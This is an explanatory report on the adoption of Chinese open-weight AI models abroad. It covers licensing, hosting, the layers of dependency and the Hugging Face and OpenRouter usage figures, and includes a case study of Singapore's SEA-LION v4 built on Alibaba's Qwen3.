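# Why governments and companies outside China adopt Chinese open-weight AI models, and what they come to depend on

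## What did the Stanford brief report, and what does adopting an open-weight model involve?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and which determine how it responds to users. Many developers, including OpenAI for its leading models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. Since early 2025, many of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models. Governments and companies outside China have begun to build on models from both.

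Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published *Beyond DeepSeek*, an often-cited policy brief on the spread of Chinese open-weight models, on 16 December 2025. Press reports in January 2026 that mentioned a "Stanford analysis" of Chinese AI were referring to this brief. Caroline Meinhardt, Sabina Nong, Graham Webster, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning wrote it while policymakers were weighing limits on who may build the most advanced AI. They wanted to show how many Chinese developers there were besides DeepSeek, and what the spread of their models might mean for other countries.

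Most of the brief is about the developers. Adoption abroad gets a few paragraphs, and the two cases that the press picked up get one sentence each, with links to news coverage. In a passage about how Alibaba hopes to make money, the brief reports that Singapore's national AI programme had recently decided "to build its flagship LLM on Qwen3", Alibaba's 2025 family of large language models (LLMs), and that such adoption may bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. In a passage about dependency, it reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and cloud company, "has marketed DeepSeek integration as part of its cloud offerings" in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

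Press reports sometimes used stronger wording than the brief. In the key points at the top of The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Singapore's programme "relies on" Qwen and Huawei "distributes" DeepSeek across Africa, although the body of the article stays close to the brief. A programme that builds one model on Qwen3 may choose a different base for the next, and it would be dependent on Qwen only if it could not easily switch. Marketing DeepSeek in Africa also doesn't show that many people there buy it, and the brief gives no count of Huawei's African customers.

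### What an adopter gets

Meinhardt and colleagues call a model open if its weights are "free to download, use, and modify". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers reach the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Many in the field reserve "open source" for open-weight models whose developers also share the training data and the code used to train the model, which few do. The brief profiles four Chinese model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5). For each, it lists the weights, architecture and code as open, but not the training data. An adopter can therefore run and modify Qwen3, but cannot inspect the data Alibaba trained it on or rebuild the model from scratch.

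Adopters usually take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further, which costs far less than building one from scratch. Continued pre-training feeds the base model large amounts of raw text, for example in a language it handles badly. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses selected examples of the task or style the adopter wants. A third method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. The result is a derivative model, which its maker may publish for others to build on.

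DeepSeek has also made derivatives, by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and from Llama 3, by the American company Meta, to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its large R1 model. A firm that runs one of the Llama versions is using an American base model with additional Chinese training, so "Chinese model" is a less exact label than the debate implies.

The licence determines what an adopter may lawfully do. Permissive licences allow commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. The two usual ones are Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3, and the MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1. Apache 2.0 also grants users rights to any patents contributors hold in the work, while the MIT licence has no such clause. Moonshot AI modified the MIT licence for Kimi K2 to require products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million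 in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

Terms were tighter not long before. Alibaba had restricted the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research in 2024, for instance. By August 2026 the permissive licences dominated. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, tracked 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, and according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), 59 percent of them carried Apache 2.0 and 22 percent MIT, and none was limited to non-commercial use. (CCPIT is a Chinese trade-promotion body, which reprinted the story from the newspaper *China Daily*; the figures are Hugging Face's.)

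A ministry or a mid-sized company may have a licence to run a model but lack a computer that can hold it. Models range from under a billion parameters to more than a trillion, and a parameter is effectively one weight. Meinhardt and colleagues note that a phone can run a model of about one billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills about a terabyte of memory, which requires a server with several expensive AI chips working together. Many Chinese developers greatly reduce the computing work with a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the piece of text it reads or writes at one step. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, but the server still has to store all of them. The largest models also keep growing. CCPIT reports that the biggest open release from Chinese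 laboratories each month in 2026 ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters.

### Three ways to use the model

An adopter has the most control when it runs the model on its own servers. It downloads the model's files, loads them onto its chips and connects its applications to them. Questions and answers stay inside its own network, and the developer cannot switch the model off because the model runs without any connection to the developer. But the adopter pays for the chips, electricity and engineers, even on days when no one uses the model.

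Some buyers think this is worth it. Edward Chen, chief AI officer of the Singaporean technology services company NCS, said ahead of a company forum in July 2026 that customers, "even government customers", were very open to running Chinese open-weight models on their own infrastructure. He said this cost a fraction of what Western closed models do. Computer Weekly, which reported the remarks, adds that NCS has built Qwen into its own products. NCS sells in the market Chen was describing, though he is well placed to know what clients ask for.

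An adopter without servers can rent the model from a third-party host, a company that has downloaded the same weights and sells access to them. Hugging Face and many cloud companies offer this. The host handles the prompts and answers, and the Chinese developer sees neither. The host can end the service, and a government with power over the host can order it to. This is a current concern for customers of American clouds. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, point out that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and read the promise as an admission that American jurisdiction still reaches European customers. Open weights make this dependency easier to escape, because if one host stops, another can offer the identical model. The customer has to move its applications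 but doesn't need to retrain anything.

An adopter can also use the developer's own service, or the cloud of another Chinese company that hosts the model. The open weights then make little practical difference, because the customer never handles them. Under its API terms, DeepSeek (2025) may suspend or terminate services as technology and laws change, with notice to customers whose rights the change affects. DeepSeek does not promise that the service will remain available in any given jurisdiction, and it caps its liability at what the customer spent in the previous twelve months. Much of this is ordinary for API providers, and American suppliers reserve similar rights. A foreign government would look more closely at the disputes clause, which says that mainland Chinese law governs the contract and that, if negotiation fails, the case goes to the court with jurisdiction over DeepSeek's registered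 office in Hangzhou.

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. The policy does not cover end users of applications that other companies build on the API. The company that runs the application is responsible to those users and must publish its own privacy policy, but DeepSeek still receives what they write because its model has to process it.

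Chinese companies can, however, run their services outside China. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* reports that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though some of the Chinese services there cannot process AI workloads. Data in such a zone may never leave the region, but a Chinese company still controls it. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that this control could expose information to the Chinese government or to corporate competitors, by legal means or otherwise. They say that using a local server or a trusted host greatly reduces this risk, and they give no example of such exposure happening to a foreign customer of these models. They also expect many users to choose the developers' apps and APIs even though the weights are open.

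### Where dependency can arise

Governments worried about dependence often speak of sovereign AI, meaning AI that they can run and control without a foreign supplier's consent. Almost no government can achieve this in full. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five countries' approaches, including Singapore's, and describes sovereign AI as a spectrum rather than a choice between fully open and fully closed. It is more useful to ask who supplies each thing that a working AI service needs, and what would happen if that supplier stopped.

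| Layer | What the adopter needs | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the files | The copy keeps working |
| Licence | Permission to use and alter this version | Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for those who keep to its terms; the next version may have other terms |
| Hosting | Servers, or a company that rents them out | An adopter with its own servers carries on; a tenant has to move |
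| Chips and their software | Processors, and code that runs the model on them | Installed chips keep working, but the adopter cannot expand or replace them |
| Technical support | People who can install, adapt and repair the system | A skilled team copes; a customer without one may be stuck |
| Future versions | Newer models and corrections of known faults | The adopter keeps an ageing model or moves to another base |

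Downloading the weights under a permissive licence covers the top two rows but not the other four, some of which involve suppliers outside China. An adopter that runs Qwen on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, depends on Nvidia and on American export rules. Those rules delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of chips for its first supercomputer, according to the 2026 survey by Meinhardt and colleagues. Changing chip makers later is also expensive because it can mean rewriting large amounts of code. The survey concludes that open models lower dependency "specifically at the model layer", while deployment at scale still usually requires proprietary hardware and cloud services.

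Adopting an open-weight model can involve ongoing support from its developer, which is easy to overlook. Within China, at least 72 local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report that the 2025 brief cites. State media described local technical partners installing and fine-tuning the models, with a feedback loop to DeepSeek's own model team. The users still relied on the developer for improvements, even though their systems were adapted locally.

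The brief's main claim about dependency is that its extent varies with how much one supplier bundles together, from the hardware up to the model. Meinhardt and colleagues do not explain why, but two hypothetical adopters illustrate the reason. The first downloads Qwen3, runs it on chips it already owns and employs engineers who understand it. If Alibaba broke off all contact tomorrow, this adopter would lose only future versions. The second rents DeepSeek's model from a cloud company that also supplies the chips, software and technicians. If that company withdrew, the adopter could still download the weights, but its service would be down until it had new servers, software and staff. The two adopters' dependence would differ in this way even if they used the same model. The second adopter depends mostly on the cloud company rather than on DeepSeek, the model's developer.

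The 2026 survey gives this some support, finding that "full-stack" packages, which cover every layer from chips to applications, tend to deepen a customer's lock-in. It examined packages from American companies, mainly Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and from smaller firms elsewhere, so applying the finding to Huawei is an inference, though a reasonable one. Counting layers is also only a rough measure of dependence, because one layer that an adopter cannot replace for two years matters more than three it could replace in a month. For most countries, chips are the hardest layer to replace.

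Dependence on a Chinese supplier also has to be weighed against dependence on an American one. A customer of a closed American model relies on the developer for access every day and cannot take the model elsewhere. The brief suggests that Chinese open-weight models may reduce the world's reliance on American API companies. An adopter could sensibly prefer a model it can keep to a better one it can only access through the developer.

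### Why adopt one at all?

The brief's general explanation is that users took up DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and "good enough for many use cases", though not the best at everything. Meinhardt and colleagues expect this to matter most in low- and middle-income countries, where few organisations could build an advanced model themselves, but they apply the same reasoning to American companies. They largely infer this explanation from the fact that adoption grew quickly while closed models still performed slightly better, so something other than top performance must have attracted users. The inference is plausible, but it judges motives from download figures and what the brief itself calls "anecdotal stories", and they ask for better data on real deployments.

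Being free, adaptable and cheap to run is a reason to choose an open-weight model over a closed one, but not to choose a Chinese one, since Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open weights. Quality may be one reason to choose a Chinese model. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above OpenAI's best open model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between answers, though the brief warns that developers can game it. Language coverage may be another, since Alibaba says that Qwen3 supports 119 languages. Some customers may hardly have chosen a model at all, and may use DeepSeek because their cloud company happened to offer it.

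The brief's account is best treated as a hypothesis to test against each case. A case supports it if the adopter compared several open models and picked the Chinese one for its cost or its performance on the task. The account is weaker if a non-Chinese open model would have done as well and the adopter chose the Chinese one because of a sales relationship, a subsidy or politics.

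## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used outside China?

The brief infers why people adopt Chinese models partly from how quickly adoption grew, so it matters what the adoption figures measure. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model directly, because downloaded copies send nothing back to the developer. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore point to substitutes, mainly downloads from Hugging Face, the derivative models that people publish there, and traffic through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one API. Among open-weight models, Chinese ones lead American ones on all three measures. The size of the lead varies by measure, and none of the measures separates use outside China from use inside it.

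### Downloads

Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to the brief, Chinese developers' models made up 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads and American developers' models 15.8 percent. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of LLMs. That lead was tiny at first. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, put the cumulative totals that month at 325.4 million for Qwen and 323.7 million for Llama. By March 2026 Qwen had reached 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. (Their ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in American open models, also supplied the brief's download chart.)

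Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. A summary, daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. People now usually quote the 41 percent figure. In August 2026, when the data were about six months old, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still using it, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

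The difference between 17 and 41 percent probably reflects how the two counts treat downloads not credited to either country, rather than growth alone. The American share also more than doubled, which Chinese growth can't explain. Hugging Face says that models from individual users or groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads in the platform's history. A count that leaves out many of these, or assigns them to countries, raises both national shares. The Chinese lead changed little, from about 8 percent more downloads than American models in the brief's figures to about 12 percent more in Hugging Face's.

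Narrower counts give China a bigger lead. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers only popular new models, using figures from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face data. AI World uses the same project's data to count downloads up to one year after a model's release, and finds a Chinese share of over 45 percent. Lambert and Brand follow only language models, about 1,500 of them from the main Chinese, American and European developers.

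| Source | Period | Chinese share | American share | Models counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | All on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, with dates and American share from daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Hugging Face downloads; treatment of models without a country unclear |
| The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | Popular new models |
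| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% (calculated from their totals) | 35% (calculated) | About 1,500 language models |

Lambert and Brand's count is the most useful of these for showing which LLMs people build on, because Hugging Face as a whole is full of small components whose use few people would consider adopting anyone's AI. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report, gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software compare and search text. Users and their programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, more than the 1.15 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded in over two years for all the Chinese language models on their list combined.

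Even for LLMs, download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. Many software teams run automatic tests that may download a model again each time someone changes the code, and they tend to use small models because these load quickly. A large deployment may add almost nothing to the count, because a company can download a model once and answer millions of queries with it, and cloud companies keep their own copies for customers. Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, could account for only a handful of downloads, however many customers it serves.

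Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from small models, whose counts automatic downloads inflate most. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had a total of 32.9 million downloads. That was about as many as the combined total for all models from six rival developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

Competition is much closer among larger models. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes, and in May 2026 American models had the most downloads in the four classes from 7 to 250 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the leading Chinese model of similar size, a version of Qwen3, had 4.4 million. DeepSeek-R1 led the class above 250 billion. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models such as Llama 3.1, but age does not explain gpt-oss's lead over Qwen3, which came out months earlier. A ministry or company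 that wants one capable model for its own server may well choose from these middle classes, and the headline shares are a poor guide to which models lead there.

Alibaba reports a much higher figure than any of these. It told Bloomberg in August 2026 that its open-weight models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That averages 500 million a month, more than three times the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Alibaba may have included other platforms or kinds of model, but the article gives no breakdown. It compares the total with Hugging Face's 2026 counts for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), which may not cover the same things.

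### Derivative models

According to the brief, "Chinese fine-tuned or derivative models" made up 63 percent of all new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. The chart behind this figure sorts models by the region of the base model, not by who fine-tuned them, so a version of Qwen that a student in Brazil fine-tuned counts as Chinese. The figure therefore shows what people around the world, including in China, choose to build on.

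By February 2026, Chinese models' share of derivatives had risen to 70 percent, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent, so nearly all of the apparent Chinese lead comes from one company. DeepSeek is much better known to the public but has few derivatives by comparison.

Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives has kept growing since, and passed 113,000 in March 2026. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448, against 82,506 for Google, and said some 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. The autumn report put the number above 170,000, about what that daily rate would produce, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. Alibaba told Bloomberg in August that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives. The two companies may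 define derivatives differently, since Hugging Face's March count also passed 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

Publishing a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a file, so it is better evidence that someone worked with the model, though some derivatives take little effort. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that lets them run on ordinary computers, and conversion involves no further training. Lambert and Brand exclude such repackaging from their 70 percent figure, along with derivatives that have five or fewer downloads. Across the platform, 85.6 percent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

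Derivative counts also miss many of the companies and governments most relevant to this report, because they don't publish their models. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its customers' letters has good reason to keep the result private, and so does a ministry. Even when a model is published, its label may obscure its origin. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models, but a count by developer nationality would list them as American.

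### OpenRouter

Nearly all the download and derivative figures come from one platform, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenRouter provides a separate check because it counts the tokens that pass through its service, which measures actual use.

Lambert and Brand obtained historical data from OpenRouter on the ten most used open models each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens those models handled rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. The data exclude closed models and less used open ones, so these figures are not shares of all tokens on OpenRouter.

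Chinese models later did well against closed models too. In mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a passage on AI agents, Hugging Face's autumn report says the latest DeepSeek and GLM models together handled about a fifth of the relevant requests on OpenRouter, according to 凤凰网科技's summary. This figure covers only two developers' newest models and counts requests rather than tokens, so it does not show a fall from 72.7 percent.

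OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to compare prices or switch models quickly. A large company with a contract with OpenAI or Microsoft has less reason to use it, and a government running Qwen on its own servers sends no traffic through it. Token counts also give more weight to cheap models that do bulk work. The Wallstreetcn article describes companies sending routine tasks to inexpensive models, some of them Chinese, and keeping the most expensive models for difficult tasks. A Chinese model could process most of such a company's tokens while an American one did the work the company cared about most.

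Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, reported that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform in June 2026, according to the same article. Chinese open-weight models therefore handled less than a third of the requests, and closed models handled most of them.

OpenRouter's figures also show that these customers change models quickly, so they can use Chinese models heavily without depending on any one of them. Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, at least among the ten models the data cover. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6 percent in June 2025 to 31.1 percent the following January. By then MiMo-V2-Flash, which the phone maker Xiaomi had released only in December, held 27.2 percent.

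Lambert and Brand argue that downloads, despite their faults, correlate strongly with the other usage data. The measures agree at the country level, where China leads on all those they use, but differ on individual developers. Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter in January 2026, and Xiaomi's downloads showed no surge comparable to the one in its OpenRouter use. Which Chinese company foreigners appear to rely on therefore depends on the source.

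### Countries, governments and working services

The worldwide totals include users in China, possibly a great many. Hugging Face reports that people typically use models most in the regions where they were made. Some of Qwen's lead must therefore come from Chinese developers, and their use can't be subtracted from the published shares.

Rockbridge Network Korea, a South Korean think tank, avoided this problem by selecting models by where their developers are based. It examined 1,845 models that accounts based in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3 percent, American models for 35.9 percent and South Korean models for 14.9 percent. Qwen alone was the base for 864. The Chinese share had been 1.2 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026),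 an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports these figures and attributes them to the *Korea Times* and *Chosun Daily*.

This is the clearest evidence here that developers outside China have moved to Chinese base models in large numbers. It is more telling because South Korea has strong AI companies of its own and a government programme to support them. But the study covers only published models in one country, and it counts weekend experiments and commercial products equally.

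Website traffic, the subject of a January 2026 study by the American think tank RAND, measures a different kind of use. Visits to a site such as DeepSeek's show how many people use the company's own chatbot, which is relevant to worries about personal data going to China. They show little about the use of open weights, because people can visit the site without downloading a model, and a hospital running DeepSeek's model on its own computers doesn't add to the site's traffic.

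None of these measures distinguishes use by a ministry from use by a student, or a working service from a test. Over 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but an account does not show which models a company uses or whether it uses them for anything important. According to The AI Wire, the platform's August report also warns that activity there does not measure API use, private deployments or market share.

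There is enough evidence to say that since the second half of 2025, developers who want open weights have most often downloaded and built on Chinese models, above all Qwen. This is well documented in at least one country outside China. The evidence is too limited to estimate how many governments use Chinese models, or what share of the world's AI use they account for once closed models are included. Claims that Chinese models "dominate" abroad usually refer to how often developers download and build on them compared with other open-weight models.

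Meinhardt and colleagues ask researchers to go beyond the "relatively basic data" from platforms such as Hugging Face and collect numbers and case studies on real deployments. For each adopter, it would be useful to record the model and version, what it is used for, which company hosts it and who could repair or replace it. Some of this information is public for individual projects, particularly where a government has announced which base model it chose.

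## Why did Singapore's national AI programme build on Alibaba's Qwen?

AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, develops a family of language models called SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, the version the Stanford brief mentions, came out in autumn 2025 and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3. AI Singapore publishes its base models, training methods and test scores, so outsiders can check much of this case. It said it chose Qwen3 for its reasoning ability and the number of languages it covers. But it also released versions built on Google's Gemma and on Apertus, a Swiss model, in the same generation, so it could carry on without Alibaba more easily than headlines about a "switch" suggested.

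### From its own model to other developers' models

Developers train most large language models on far more English and Chinese than Burmese or Tamil. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that the field had "evolved around two bodies: the West Coast and China". He added that the models reflect the worldviews in their training data.

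SEA-LION is Singapore's publicly funded attempt to fill the gap. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched a S$70 million programme in 2023 with AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR. According to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, the National Research Foundation is funding two families of models over two years. The other family, A*STAR's MERaLiON, specialises in speech. IMDA also wants the programme to train Singaporean researchers and engineers, which could make Singapore less dependent on any one model, because people who have adapted one can adapt another.

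SEA-LION first appeared in December 2023, within days of SeaLLM, a model from Alibaba's research academy for a similar set of languages (Carnegie Endowment, *Speaking in Code*, 2025). Alibaba was therefore competing with AI Singapore before it supplied the programme with a base model. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data contained 980 billion tokens in 11 languages spoken in the region, according to AI Singapore (2024). AI Singapore also gave the models their own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary suited to those languages.

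From version 2 onwards, AI Singapore further trained other developers' models. The table is based on *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, AI Singapore's public guide to the models, and the entry for version 4.5 comes from later pages on Hugging Face.

| SEA-LION version | Base models | Developers of the bases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (trained from scratch) | AI Singapore |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B | Meta |
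| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B | Meta, Google |
| 3.5 | The Llama-based version 3 models | Meta |
| 4 | Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, Apertus 8B | Google, Alibaba, Swiss public institutions |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B, a small Gemma model | Alibaba, Google |

The computing required helps explain why AI Singapore stopped training models from scratch. It can be roughly estimated by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it learns from. By that measure, Alibaba used about 170 times as much computing to train Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens as AI Singapore used to train its own 7-billion-parameter model. In 2025 AI Singapore trained Qwen3-32B on another 100 billion tokens. This took less than half the computing of its own earlier model, though Qwen3-32B is more than four times as large.

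### Did AI Singapore drop Meta and Google?

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the release as a move away from Meta's models. The trade publication Digitimes still presented it that way in July 2026, in Ho's *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (2026), whose headline continues "SEA-LION swaps Llama for Qwen".

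The headlines are partly right about Meta. Llama was a base for versions 2, 3 and 3.5 of SEA-LION, and no version 4 model uses it. But AI Singapore still offers the older Llama versions, and in February 2026 it released a safety filter built on one of them. It had also stopped relying on Llama alone well before it used Qwen. Ng, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented both a Llama model and a Gemma model as version 3 in *SEA-LION*.

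AI Singapore kept using Google's models when it adopted Qwen. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes Gemma 3 27B as the foundation the team chose for SEA-LION v4, while Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) describes Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 as the latest version of AI Singapore's model. Each company has an interest in presenting its own model as the main one, but both accounts are accurate, if incomplete, because version 4 is a set of models. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, the official collection on Hugging Face, contains eight downloads based on Gemma, seven on Qwen and two on Apertus, including compressed copies.

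AI Singapore deliberately builds on several base models. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, told the public-sector news site GovInsider in early 2026 that his team would expand its "multi-architectural strategy" in the coming months (Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*). Thian counts four foundations for the SEA-LION family: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. The Stanford brief's statement that Singapore would build "its flagship LLM on Qwen3" is a simplification, because one of the two largest version 4 models builds on Qwen3 and the other on Gemma.

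### How AI Singapore made the Qwen version

AI Singapore started from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and could already hold a conversation and reason through problems. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), AI Singapore's model card (the technical description published with a model), describes two further stages of training.

AI Singapore began with continued pre-training, using about 100 billion tokens sampled from SEA-Pile v2, a collection of more than a trillion tokens in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. In this kind of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and each error slightly changes its weights. It learns how people write in a language and some of what they write about.

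The second was post-training on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, which taught the model to respond usefully to requests in the regional languages. (AI Singapore's general guide lists only fine-tuning for this model, but the card is more specific, and Alibaba also gives the figure of 100 billion tokens.)

AI Singapore then evaluated the model on SEA-HELM, a benchmark it had developed for Southeast Asian languages. The tests cover standard tasks such as translation and summarising, instruction-following and conversation, linguistic knowledge, local culture, and the ability to spot toxic text. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, AI Singapore's card for a smaller Qwen-based model, describes using prompts in the local language, testing 100 to 1,000 items from each dataset, and averaging the results over eight runs. Every language counts equally towards the final score, so a good result in Indonesian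 can't hide a poor one in Burmese (AI Singapore, 2025).

According to Alibaba, it supplied the base model and "technical support for advanced post-training", while AI Singapore selected the regional data, optimised the model and evaluated it. The announcement gives no details of the support, such as how many engineers took part or for how long, and doesn't mention Alibaba supplying computers for the training. The card dates from 16 October 2025, more than five weeks before Alibaba's announcement on 24 November.

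### How much of the model comes from Alibaba?

Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens before AI Singapore trained it on another 100 billion, about 0.3 percent as many. Measured in tokens, nearly all of the model's training came from Alibaba.

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal in the areas it covers, so the 99.7 percent figure does not measure how closely the model behaves like Qwen3. The regional training came last and concentrated on a few languages, so each token probably affected those languages more than an average token in Alibaba's much broader mix. The 8 million question-and-answer pairs also directly affect how the model responds to users.

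A base model tends to keep its behaviour in areas that further training doesn't cover. AI Singapore trained its smaller model, which accepts images as well as text, on about 9 million pairs that were mostly text. It then tested whether the model could still interpret pictures and found that it had kept the original Qwen model's abilities. This is helpful when the model keeps a useful skill, but it could also keep political restrictions that Alibaba trained into Qwen.

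### Can it run on a laptop?

Alibaba says the model, which has 32 billion parameters, can run on a consumer laptop with 32 GB of memory. Whether it fits depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each parameter. At 16 bits, a common format for releasing weights, the parameters take up 64 GB. At 8 bits they take up 32 GB, which leaves no memory for the operating system. At 4 bits they take up 16 GB, which leaves about half the laptop's memory for everything else, including the conversation.

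The claim is therefore true of the 4-bit version, which AI Singapore publishes alongside the full one. Storing weights at 4 bits rounds them heavily, which can reduce quality, though Alibaba says the compressed versions involve no "significant performance trade-offs". Speed is a bigger limitation. The computer has to read all 16 GB of weights for each token it produces, so a laptop that reads memory at 100 GB a second could produce about six tokens a second at best. That is too slow for a busy public service, though one patient user could work with it.

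Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* calls laptop use critical for the region, because many small firms lack access to clusters of AI chips. That is a reason to want a compressed model of moderate size, but not to prefer Qwen, since Google DeepMind also says the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version can run on a 32 GB laptop.

### The reasons AI Singapore gave

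AI Singapore briefly explains its use of Qwen3 in the model card, calling it "a strong foundation" and citing its support for more than 100 languages and its advanced reasoning. IMDA says more generally that SEA-LION builds on leading open models "like Gemma, Llama and Qwen" to inherit their strengths while improving their coverage of the region's languages.

In Alibaba's announcement, Leslie Teo, who leads AI products at AI Singapore, called the collaboration a milestone for "AI inclusivity" and said the two organisations wanted the region to have AI that was "open, affordable, and locally relevant". Those are the aims of SEA-LION as a whole, and a Gemma version could meet them too. Teo didn't say why Qwen suited them better than another open model.

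The reasons for choosing Gemma are better documented. According to Google DeepMind, AI Singapore wanted a model that already handled many languages and could process images as well as text. It considered 27 billion parameters large enough to be capable and small enough to train and run efficiently. It also tested Gemma 3's tokenizer on regional languages and found it needed no changes. Tjhi had given a similar reason for using Gemma 2 in version 3, saying that its tokenizer handled the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers did. A tokenizer that splits Thai or Burmese words into many fragments makes the model slower and more expensive to use in those languages.

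Alibaba also cited the tokenizer as an advantage, saying that Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 had moved from a "sentence-piece tokenizer" to byte-pair encoding, which handled regional languages more efficiently and accurately. Computer Weekly added that this helped with non-Latin scripts such as Thai and Burmese. Alibaba's account is hard to reconcile with the model card, which shows that AI Singapore kept Qwen3's default tokenizer. SentencePiece is a software library that can itself use byte-pair encoding, so the contrast is little indication of quality. Google's tokenizer, which Tjhi had praised, uses SentencePiece.

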